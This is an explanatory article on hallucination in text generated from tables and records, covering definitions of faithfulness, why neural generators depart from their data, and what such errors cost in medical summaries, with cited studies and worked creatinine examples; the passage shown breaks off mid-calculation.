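# Hallucination in text generated from structured data: the stakes in medicine and finance, and how faithfulness is tested

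## What it means for a text to be faithful to its data

In data-to-text generation, a computer program turns structured data into prose. Structured data is information stored in named fields, such as a spreadsheet or a patient's record in a hospital database. Another common form is the triple, which links a subject to a value through a named relation, as in "Prague, capital of, Czech Republic". Table-to-text generation is the branch of data-to-text generation that describes tables. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, name journalism, financial reporting and patient information as uses in which inaccurate text is unacceptable.

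A text is faithful to its data when the data support everything it asserts. Some papers call this fidelity. Current systems write fluently, but some of their sentences conflict with the data or go beyond them, and researchers call such statements hallucinations. Researchers disagree about several borderline cases, and two tests of the same system can give different error rates simply because the testers settled those cases differently.

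### From a table to a sentence

Doctors measure a hypothetical hospital patient's creatinine once a week. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level can mean the kidneys are filtering poorly. The laboratory's upper limit of normal is 110 micromoles per litre (µmol/L).

| Date | Creatinine (µmol/L) | Upper limit (µmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 88 | 110 |
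| 10 March | 97 | 110 |
| 17 March | 131 | 110 |
| 24 March | 118 | 110 |

A programmer could describe this table with a template, "Creatinine was [value] on [date]", and have the program copy the cells into the gaps. Older systems worked broadly this way. They chose the facts to report, planned the sentences and put them into words in separate steps. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural systems do all of this at once. A neural generator is a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on many examples of text. Most generators today are language models, which take in a string of words and assign a probability to each word that might come next.

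A language model needs a string, and a table is a grid. Developers therefore linearise the table, which means that they write it out as a line of words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, did this with a template that runs along each row and then drops to the next. The creatinine table might become "On 3 March creatinine was 88 and the upper limit was 110. On 10 March creatinine was 97", and so on. The model then writes its own sentence one word at a time. If T is the linearised table and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the sentence, the probability of the whole sentence is

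P(y₁ … yₙ | T) = P(y₁ | T) × P(y₂ | T, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | T, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the sentence so far is "On 17 March creatinine was". A good model gives a high probability to 131, a lower one to 118 or 88, and a small one to numbers that aren't in the table. The program picks a word, adds it to the sentence and repeats. The table shifts the probabilities, but no rule forces the number to match the cell, which is the main difference from the template.

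A few generators, called diffusion language models, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) compared two of these with two older left-to-right models and read 30 outputs from each by hand. GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, strayed from the table's content or repeated its prompt in 40% of outputs. LLaDA, a diffusion model, did so in 10%, and 47% of its outputs were faithful. LLaDA typically stayed on topic but swapped one name for another, a smaller mistake that is harder to spot. LLaDA is also nearly seventy times the size of GPT-2, so the comparison cannot show that the method of writing caused the difference.

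### Surface statements and logical statements

"It was 131 on 17 March" is a faithful surface statement because it restates one row of the creatinine table. "It was above the limit on two of the four dates" is also faithful, but no cell contains it, so a reader has to compare each result with the limit of 110 and count how many exceed it. Sentences that follow from a table only after counting, comparing, ranking or calculating are logical statements. Chen and colleagues give the example of a medal table, where it is a surface statement that Canada won three gold medals and a logical statement that Canada won one more gold than Mexico. They built the LogicNLG benchmark from sentences that need this kind of inference.

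Small words carry much of the weight in logical statements. Eida and colleagues study quantifiers such as "all", "no" and "most", which formal semantics treats as relations between two sets. "Most R are S" is true when more than half of the members of R also belong to S:

|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

Suppose a table lists four creatinine tests, two of which are above the limit of 110. "Most tests were above the limit" is false, because "most" means more than half, but "at least half of the tests were above the limit" is true. A generator can therefore get every value right and still make a false statement by choosing the wrong phrase.

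Eida and colleagues measured how often something like this happens. They had four openly available language models write about 20 quantified statements on each of 100 synthetic tables, then scored the statements for grounding and accuracy. A statement was grounded if it mentioned only columns, entries and values present in the table, and accurate if it was true of the table. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 100% for grounding and 48.7% for accuracy. The researchers checked accuracy with short programs written by a language model, so faulty programs may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, this model would have had a perfect score on a test that looked only for names and numbers absent from the table. Larger models did much better, and the best of the four, GPT-OSS-120B, was accurate more than 90% of the time. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text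 Generation*, nevertheless find that factual errors persist in systems built on large language models, especially where the text draws deeper inferences.

Some counts also assume that the table is complete. "The patient had four creatinine tests in March" follows from the table only if the table lists every test from that month. "Two of the four dates" does not need this assumption, because it refers only to dates in the table. A tester has to decide that the table is complete before accepting the first statement.

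### Contradictions, additions and omissions

A hallucination that conflicts with the data is a contradiction. "It rose at every test" contradicts the creatinine table, where the level rose from 88 to 97 and then to 131 but fell to 118 at the last test. A claim that the data can neither confirm nor refute is an unsupported addition. "The antibiotic caused the rise" is an example, because the table has no column for drugs and four dated numbers can't establish or rule out a cause.

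Much of the literature calls a contradiction of the data an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms this way and gives an example from basketball. The table records 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets, so a generated report that gives the team's record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The report also mentions a run of recent wins, which is an extrinsic hallucination because a table about a single game cannot confirm it or rule it out.

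An omission is a fact that the text should have reported but did not. "Creatinine was 88 on 3 March and 97 on 10 March" is faithful in every word, but a doctor who read only that sentence would miss both abnormal results. Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on the purpose of the text, since a summary has to leave most things out. This is a good reason to count omissions separately from hallucinations, as *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) does. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) instead deducts marks for omissions within a single faithfulness score, so a low score may mean that the text contains invented facts or that it leaves facts out.

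Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in different ways. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) classifies errors by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms that are in the source, and an extrinsic one brings in terms from outside. This scheme and that of Ji and colleagues can give opposite labels to the same sentence. "Creatinine was 140 on 17 March" contradicts the table, so Ji and colleagues would call it intrinsic, but the number 140 comes from outside the table, which makes it extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues. "Creatinine stayed above 110 all week from 17 to 24 March" uses only material from the table, so it is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, but it is extrinsic for Ji and colleagues because the table has no results for the days in between. The definition in Ji and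 colleagues' survey is easier to apply in testing, because a checker can compare a sentence with a table without guessing how the generator came by a word.

Papers also differ in what they call a hallucination. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) uses the word only for unsupported additions and counts contradictions as factual errors. It does not count an addition as a hallucination if the reference text, a human-written description paired with the data, also contains it. This exception is questionable because a human writer may know things that the data do not include. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and finds that only 35% of recent papers on the subject do the same. Under that definition, an unsupported addition that turns out to be correct is not a hallucination.

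Closeness to a reference text is a poor guide to faithfulness. When Merimi and colleagues gave the model LLaDA a few sample descriptions to imitate, its score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference text, rose from 11.3 to 22.0. But an automatic estimate of how well the table supported the output fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

Some sentences mislead without being false. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a basketball report that names the Grizzlies' leading scorer and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would call any statement that leads the reader to a false belief a hallucination, and objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no question. The error-marking instructions in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*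 (2026) instead list "misleading" as a separate category, alongside "incorrect" and "not checkable". "By 24 March creatinine had come down to 118" would count as misleading if the reader did not know that the limit is 110. A separate category seems better, because two people can agree that the data literally support a sentence and still disagree about what a reader would take from it.

### Faithfulness and truth

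Suppose the laboratory's instrument read 113 on 17 March and a clerk typed 131 into the table. The sentence "it was 131 on 17 March" is false but faithful, because it matches the table, and a sentence giving the correct figure of 113 would be unfaithful. Similarly, the antibiotic may have caused the rise, but a generator that had only the table would have been guessing if it said so.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from truth. They hold that every judgement of hallucination depends on a reference world, which is whatever the judge treats as settling the facts, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. A test of faithfulness uses the table as the reference world and gives it priority over every other source, while a test of truth uses the actual world. When the table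 is the reference, a claim that contradicts it is false and an addition it doesn't support is unknown. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, which seems too lenient for a patient's record because a reader can't tell an invented cause from a recorded one.

Thomson and Reiter take the opposite view and ask their annotators to mark what is untrue in the real world, whether or not it is in the data. In one of their examples, the data list a game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but have no field for the venue. If the system writes that the game took place in Memphis, that is always an error under a strict test of faithfulness. Under a test of truth, it is an error only in the rare case that the team played its home game elsewhere. Thomson and Reiter think their approach fits what users want. They add that people who know the sport find it easier, because they don't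 have to check whether something they know to be true is also in the data.

Their argument is persuasive for basketball, where anyone can look up the result, but less so for a hospital patient. Establishing the patient's true creatinine level would mean going back to the laboratory, while anyone who has the table can check whether a sentence is faithful to it. Testing for faithfulness also avoids blaming the generator for a clerk's typing error. The drawback, which most researchers accept, is that a perfectly faithful text passes on every mistake in the record. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that checking against the input was by far the most common practice. Only seven papers checked against outside knowledge, and in eleven the standard was unclear.

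In practice the two standards often agree. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in one-sentence news summaries were also factually wrong. Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, and models that have absorbed more knowledge may well be right more often when they add facts. But that knowledge can also lead a model to depart from its data. Kochelka and colleagues gave nine models sets of triples in which they had replaced some true values with false ones. The data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. Such lapses were uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model (a language model that grades the output of others) scored texts from falsified data only 0.05 points below texts from true data.

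A definition of faithfulness must also settle how much outside knowledge a sentence may use. Maynez and colleagues do not count information as hallucinated if a reader can infer it from the source, but such inferences usually depend on some knowledge that the source does not contain. Converting 131 µmol/L to 1.48 milligrams per decilitre requires a conversion factor that is not in the table, and few people would object. Writing "The patient's kidneys were failing" requires a medical judgement that four numbers do not justify. A reader who commented on Reiter's post gives two borderline cases. If a record lists type 1 diabetes, a text may call the patient dependent on insulin, because type 1 diabetes implies it. If the record lists type 2 diabetes, the same words are a hallucination unless the record mentions insulin dependence elsewhere. A workable rule is to allow definitions and fixed conversions,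 and to treat anything that is merely likely as unsupported.

### The order of work in a test

A tester begins by writing these decisions down, with examples, as Schmidtová and colleagues recommend. The tester then chooses tables and has the system describe them. People mark the errors in a sample of the output by hand, and automatic checkers go through the rest. Some checkers match words against cells, some estimate whether the sentence is true given the table, some turn the sentence into a small program and run it on the table, and some use a judge model. Finally, the tester compares the checkers' results with the human marks and corrects the score for the mistakes this reveals.

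## Why neural generators depart from their data

Testers who know what causes errors can choose tables that expose them. Researchers have traced these errors to training texts that include information missing from the table, models' tendency to favor fluent phrases over the data, left-to-right generation, and weak counting and arithmetic. Much of the evidence comes from small networks built around 2020, and some of these causes matter much less in the models of 2025 and 2026.

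### Reference texts that go beyond the table

For years, developers trained generators on thousands of tables, each paired with a reference text. Training raises the probability of every word in the reference, given the table and the words before it, even when the word states a fact that the table lacks. Since the model can't get that fact from the table, it can only learn that some fact of that kind usually comes at that point in the sentence. Given a new table, it puts something plausible there.

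WikiBio, a collection of about 728,000 biographies from Wikipedia, has this problem on a large scale. It pairs the infobox, the summary table beside an article, with the article's first sentence, which serves as the reference text. The volunteers who wrote those sentences weren't describing the infobox. For example, the sentence about the drummer Michael Dahlquist names his band, Silkworm, but the infobox doesn't. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers per example whether the table supported everything in the reference, and took the majority answer. By that measure, 62% of the references contained extra information. This figure is rough because the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. Their agreement was 0.30 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is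 chance and 1 is perfect. Even if the true share were half as large, more than 200,000 examples would train a model to add information that isn't in the table.

The obvious remedy is to remove the bad examples. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, scored each WikiBio reference by the share of its words that do not appear in the table:

h = 1 − |W_text ∩ W_table| / |W_text|

Here W_text is the set of words in the reference and W_table is the set of words in the table. A generator trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data reported less and was barely more accurate. On PARENT, which compares a text with both the table and the reference, its precision rose from 75.9 to 76.3 while its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

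Cleaning works better on data with milder noise. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, worked with E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions that crowd workers wrote from lists of attributes. They kept the human texts and used a script to correct the attributes to match. This cut the error rate of a generator called TGen from 4.27% of attributes to 0.12%. But nearly all of TGen's errors had been omissions, and its hallucinated additions fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%. When the researchers corrected only the examples with added facts, the total error rate was still 3.09%. The experiment is good evidence that a generator learns omissions from the human texts it trains on, but weak evidence about invented facts.

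Filippova's own remedy was to keep every training example and label it by how noisy it was. The method sorts the examples into five equal groups by their noise score h and adds the group's tag to the start of each input. The model can then learn that extra facts go with the noisy tags. When the model describes a new table, the developer always supplies the tag for the least noisy group. Human raters judged 76% of the tagged model's sentences fully faithful, compared with 51% of the ordinary model's. The tagged model's sentences covered slightly fewer table cells, 4.3 on average instead of 4.5.

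*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) uses similar tags to compensate for a weakness in contrastive learning, which trains a model to prefer a good text to a bad one. The noisy reference served as the good text, so some hallucinations remained.

Large models can now describe a table from a prompt alone, without training on pairs of tables and texts. The problem returns when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on such pairs. In *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2025) tested five model families, the newest of which was Llama 2. They found that reference texts that diverged from the data typically made the output less consistent with it.

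Good references can reduce errors in newer models. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* tests Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning on WebNLG, a set of triples with human descriptions that keep closely to them. Errors in ice hockey reports, as counted by a judge model, fell from 0.63 to 0.02 per text. Fine-tuning on a set with automatically constructed references gave worse results in most subject areas. Good references were not enough for a much smaller model, however. After the same WebNLG training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 made 16.66 errors per weather report, up from 6.10.

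The small model did much better when the fine-tuned large model wrote its training texts. These texts contained few outside facts because the large model wrote them from the tables. The small model's unsupported additions fell from 0.53 per text to 0.05, but it still made 1.13 incorrect statements per text, misreporting facts it had been given.

### Fluent phrases that displace the data

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, give the example of Frank Lino, a member of a New York crime family. His infobox contains his birth date, his birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". An ordinary generator described him as "an American criminal defense attorney". Nothing in the infobox supports this, but "FBI" is loosely related to "criminal defense attorney", which is a common phrase.

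The arithmetic of word choice explains how this can happen. The generator that Tian and colleagues studied gives each possible next word one score from the table and another from the words already written. The probability of a word w is proportional to

exp(s_table(w) + s_text(w)) = exp(s_table(w)) × exp(s_text(w))

Suppose a sentence about the creatinine table begins "By 24 March creatinine had returned to". The table might make "118" four times as likely as "normal". But "returned to normal" is a common phrase, so the wording might make "normal" twenty times as likely as "118". Multiplying the two ratios makes "normal" five times as likely as "118", although 118 is above the limit of 110. In a large language model the two influences mix at every stage of the calculation, so nobody can separate them this neatly, but common wording can still outweigh the table.

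Filippova finds noise in the training data by comparing two models that learn to predict the reference texts, identical except that only one has access to the table. Suppose the table lists a person's profession but not a nationality, and the reference has "French" after "is a". The model with the table gives most of its probability to "writer", while the model without it spreads its probability over more words and so gives "French" a higher probability. A word counts as unsupported when the model with the table ranks another word first and gives the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table does. Unlike word overlap, this method can accept a sensible inference. For example, it did not penalise a reference that called a man a footballer and manager when the table listed only his clubs and his years as a manager.

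Tian and colleagues' remedy, confident decoding, gives each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the table contributed to the word. P_B is the word's probability according to a language model designed to learn stock phrasing and ignore the table. A routine word such as "born" gets a high score because its P_B is high. "Attorney", with an A of 0.3 and a P_B of 0.05, would score only about 0.34. During training, the method tends to skip low-scoring words in the reference, and during writing it shifts probability towards high-scoring ones. With this method, Frank Lino's description ends at "is an American".

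In Tian and colleagues' own test, the share of faithful sentences rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Their annotators accepted any fact that appeared in the table or the reference, which is lenient when so many references contain extra facts. Fillippova's raters used a stricter standard and compared several methods on 200 WikiBio tables:

| Method | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
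|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags based on word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags based on the two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

Confident decoding produced the fewest clearly unfaithful sentences, but it also reported the least. Some of its gain probably comes from stopping early.

Large models are trained on so much text that the words already written can trigger remembered facts as well as phrases. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) tested for this by replacing the names in a set of facts with other real names or with invented ones. In a similar test by Kochelka and colleagues, false data reduced faithfulness only slightly overall. The small and medium models added unsupported facts about twice as often when they classed the data as false or fictional,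 but the large models barely changed. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

A model's memory of real-world facts interferes more when a task needs several steps. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one accurate and one with altered facts such as clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates, and asked 214 questions about each. GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on both versions when a question needed only a single row. It was 10.1 percentage points less accurate on the altered version when a question linked several tables, and 18.9 points less accurate when the question also required selecting, ordering or comparing rows. In many of the answers that changed, the model's explanation relied on real-world facts instead of the table.

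This fits with Kochelka and colleagues' result, because putting a few triples into words is closer to looking up one row than to comparing several rows. It also suggests that models are most likely to draw on memory when they write logical statements. But Wang and Liu tested question answering, mostly on small models, and did not ask the models to reason step by step. Larger models that reason first may do better.

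More training may not make a model follow its data. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that simple fine-tuning had limited success in teaching models to reason from altered facts and often damaged their existing knowledge. In another approach, described in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the model writes the name of a field and a program inserts the value. The inserted value always matches its cell, but the model can still name the wrong field or make a false claim in the surrounding text.

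### Numbers written before the comparison

Chen and colleagues identified a problem that better training texts would not remove. In their medal table, Canada has three gold medals, Mexico two and Colombia one. To write "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", a left-to-right generator has to choose "1" before it has named Mexico. It could also choose "2" at that point if it then named Colombia. If it writes "2" and then "Mexico", the sentence is false, and the generator cannot go back to change the number.

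Their remedy, coarse-to-fine generation, has the model write a template first. The template for this sentence is "[ENT] obtained [ENT] more gold medal than [ENT]", where each [ENT] stands for a name or number. The model then writes the full sentence after the template, in the same string. When it generates the number, the template already indicates that a comparison is coming, but not which country will complete it, because that name is still blank. Chen and colleagues call the method an imperfect remedy for this reason.

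Templates brought modest gains on the two automatic scores Chen and colleagues used. NLI-Acc is the share of sentences that an entailment model accepts, and SP-Acc is the share that pass after a semantic parser turns them into small programs and runs them on the table. With the medium-sized GPT-2, templates raised NLI-Acc from 74.6% to 76.4% and SP-Acc from 44.7% to 45.3%. Moving from the small GPT-2 to the medium one, without templates, had raised NLI-Acc by 5.9 points. Human judges found only slightly more than 20% of even the best system's sentences logically correct. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model whenever the parser accepted its sentence, which raised SP-Acc by 0.8 points but made the model produce more nonsense.

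Diffusion models may not avoid the problem, even though they don't write from left to right. Merimi and colleagues found that LLaDA swapped names more often after fine-tuning, and its share of faithful outputs fell from 47% to 27% in a sample of 30. The task was to describe a few highlighted cells, so the study provides little evidence about comparisons.

Current reasoning models can avoid the problem more directly, because they write out their working before the final sentence. A model can compare Canada with Mexico in its working, get the answer 1, and only then begin "Canada obtained". Results from Eida and colleagues on statements such as "Most people over 70 are retired" fit this explanation. These statements raise the same difficulty, since "most" comes before both of the groups it relates. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, got at least 90% of them right and did better than Llama 3.1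 70B, which is more than three times its size and answers directly. The two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning also has a drawback, as some reasoning models got stuck in their working and ran out of space before writing a final answer.

### Counting, ranking and choosing rows

Writing the words in a better order doesn't help if the model gets the calculation wrong. Chen and colleagues' best generator could not work out sums or averages, even though it was given only the columns that the reference sentence mentioned. The researchers limited the data this way because whole tables made the output much worse. A system describing a new table would not have this help, because it has no reference sentence.

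One remedy is to have a program calculate differences, totals and ranks beforehand and add them to the linearised table. The entry for 17 March might become "131, above the limit by 21, up 34 since the last test, highest of four". The generator can then copy a result instead of calculating it, which turns a logical statement into a surface statement. But someone has to decide in advance which results to include. A column of 15 numbers has 105 pairwise differences, and adding them all would make the original data hard to find.

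The alternative is to calculate only what a particular sentence needs. Eida and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Pérez and colleagues that does this with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For the creatinine table, a model could write this query:

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tests WHERE creatinine > upper_limit

The database runs the query and returns 2, and the model writes a sentence around that number. Python code can do the same job. A related method called PLoG trains a generator to write small programs from tables before it learns to write sentences. The database will count correctly, but the query may be wrong. If the database holds many patients and the query doesn't specify one, it will count everyone's abnormal results. The model can also add a false claim when it writes the sentence, such as that both results came after a change of treatment.

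Current models can do much of this work without tools. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 94.6% of Wang and Liu's hardest questions correctly when the data matched the real world, and 89.2% when they didn't. Writing a whole report gives a model more chances to make errors. On the test data in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 errors in each weather report and 1.05 in each description of a mobile phone. Weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain all of these errors, because a phone description mostly restates the specifications, while a weather report has to summarise a long series of numbers.

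## What errors cost when the data are medical

Much of a patient's record is structured data, including laboratory results, medication lists and vital signs. Several kinds of reader use text written from these data. Nurses use shift summaries when they take over a patient, and family doctors use discharge summaries to find out what happened in hospital and what still needs follow-up. Insurers read letters asking them to approve a treatment. Health apps describe users' own readings to them, often with no clinician involved. Regulators and prescribers use prose written from tables of trial results to judge whether a drug works.

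Doctors want text because the data take a long time to read. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, timed family doctors as they read simulated patient records. The median time was just over 7 minutes, and a standard UK appointment lasts 10. GPT-4 wrote a summary in 16 seconds. A doctor who reads only the summary saves those 7 minutes but can't notice any place where it disagrees with the record.

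### How an error changes a decision

A wrong value can make a healthy patient look ill. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations in hospital documents, gives the example of a normal blood glucose of 96 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) that appears in the text as 196. The false value suggests diabetes, so a doctor might start treatment the patient doesn't need. The opposite mistake would hide a patient's diabetes. Wrong units can produce larger errors that are easier to notice. British laboratories report 96 mg/dL as 5.3 millimoles per litre, and if the text gave that number as 5.3 mg/dL, it would describe a patient close to death. Most clinicians would question that figure but might not question 196, which looks like an ordinary result.

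A correct value can also mislead if the text compares it with the wrong limit. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* notes that laboratory reports often contain information that depends on the method or instrument. A model that applies a typical limit from its training instead of the laboratory's own could describe a normal result as high.

Doctors often act on the direction of a result as well as its level. If the model writes that creatinine is still rising when it has fallen from 131 to 118, a doctor trying to protect the kidneys might stop a useful drug. Readers rely on generated text for trends. *BT-Nurse*, by Hunter, Freer and colleagues, tested a program that wrote shift summaries for nurses in neonatal intensive care, and one nurse commented that the program had picked up a change in heart rate that she had missed.

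Timing errors can point a doctor to the wrong cause. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied daily summaries of readings from people with dementia living at home. One person's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, reached 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The model gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. A doctor would think the episode mild and brief, and could wrongly rule out a drug taken at 14:00 as the cause. A system can also present old information as current. BT-Nurse sometimes listed problems that staff had already resolved, because it misread a database table.

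Confusing two patients is potentially worse, since clinicians could treat one patient based on another's allergies or doses. An ordinary test of faithfulness may miss this error if a faulty query retrieves the wrong patient's results, because the text will still match the data the generator received. To catch it, the tester has to compare the text with the right patient's record.

Shemtob and colleagues found that GPT-4 had invented a cause in one of its summaries, attributing an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose of metformin because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The next doctor might decide metformin was failing and add a second drug, or assume the test had been done recently and not order one.

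A missed abnormal result is hard to notice because the text may not look odd. Another person in Shukla and colleagues' data had a systolic pressure of 177, well above the limit of 140, but the model wrote that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". This sentence contradicts the data as well as omitting the abnormal result. It is worse than leaving blood pressure out, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check.

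### Trials in neonatal intensive care

Some of the most useful evidence on how such text affects decisions predates today's language models. BabyTalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, built rule-based systems for neonatal intensive care, where monitors record a baby's heart rate and oxygen levels every second. The project drew on an experiment reported in *A Comparison of Graphical and Textual Presentations* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005). In it, 40 neonatal doctors and nurses saw medical scenarios, half as graphs and half as text that two experts had written, and tried to choose the right actions from a list of 18. They made better decisions with the text.

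*Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009) describes BT-45, a program that summarised about 45 minutes of signals, drug doses and changes to equipment settings. In an experiment away from the ward, text by human experts again led to better decisions than graphs did, but BT-45's text did not. This kind of experiment is more informative than a count of errors because it measures how the text affects readers' decisions.

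Hunter and colleagues tested BT-Nurse, a later BabyTalk system, for two months on live patient records at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. In 165 trials, each one nurse's rating of one summary, nurses agreed that the summary was accurate 70.3% of the time, disagreed 5.5% of the time, and were neutral in the rest. In their written comments, they mentioned missing content 109 times and incorrect content 46 times. Many of the requests for more content concerned topics the program did not cover, such as nutrition. Other omissions mattered because of the particular patient. BT-Nurse never reported the size of a baby's breathing tube, which usually matters little, but one nurse wanted it included because the baby was very small.

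Some of the incorrect content came from mistakes in the patient record, but most came from software bugs. Rules prevent a program from writing a familiar phrase that the data don't support, as neural generators do, but the program can still read the wrong row.

### Language models writing from health records

Shukla and colleagues' study is the clearest recent test on structured readings. They used fixed limits to find every abnormal result in 100 days of data, each day from one person, and counted how many the model-written summaries included. When four small open models were given the raw readings, their summaries included between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormal results. When a program first calculated averages, extremes and warning flags, the same models' summaries included between 18.8% and 36.7%. Summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given graphs of the readings, included 45.7%. A summary's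 clarity did not show how complete it was. Llama-3-8B's summaries of the raw readings included none of the abnormal results, but a judge model gave them 4 out of 5 for clarity.

These figures don't show which input format is best, because the instructions differed. Those for the raw readings gave no normal ranges, while those for the graphs gave both the ranges and the exact phrases that the scoring program accepted. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a summary that reported a pressure of 177 without calling it high. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than half of the abnormal results when it was given the ranges and the phrases. Newer models may do better, but developers would need to test them to find out.

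In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three models summarise 500 partly synthetic menstrual-health records for patients. They used an entailment model to check each claim against the record. With a simple prompt, 24.2% of claims lacked support. Instructions to keep to the evidence and preserve uncertainty reduced this to 18.8%. Supplying plain-language definitions of medical terms reduced it to 17.8%, although the researchers then also accepted claims that the definitions supported. The more faithful summaries were harder to read, with the reading level rising from about eighth grade in US schools to eleventh. No clinician checked the automatic scores, so the true rates could be quite different.

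Results look much better when the input contains everything the text needs. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no invented drugs, clinical values or trials in 135 letters to insurers. The researchers wrote structured scenarios that supplied all the relevant facts. They warn that real records have gaps, which a model might fill from memory.

Shemtob and colleagues had GPT-4 and family doctors each summarise 70 simulated records that mixed structured lists with free text. Three other doctors rated every summary, and noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the family doctors'. The raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, and all three were co-authors of the study. The comparison is still useful because the alternative to a generated summary is usually a human one that also contains errors.

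The largest study with clinicians as judges used transcripts of mock consultations rather than structured data. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from the transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The researchers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were testing.

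Asgari and colleagues also found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and that 16.7% of these omissions were major. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm than omissions. This is true of a single error, but there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a patient was more than three times as likely to face a major error from an omission as from a hallucination.

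Hallucination rates reported for language models in medicine vary widely, so 1.47% can't be taken as the general rate. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, a review of 30 studies found rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Ayadi and colleagues' 24.2% is about 16 times Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, but Ayadi's team counted claims that an entailment model rejected, while Asgari's counted sentences that doctors rejected. The prompt also affects the rate. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 notes each, and major hallucinations ranged from 1 with one prompt to 25 with another that first broke the transcript into separate facts. A hospital needs to measure the rate on its own data, with the model and prompt it intends to use.

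### Setting a tolerance

Suppose a hospital generates 2,000 summaries a day, each with ten statements, and 0.5% of the statements are wrong. That gives 100 wrong statements among 20,000. If the errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

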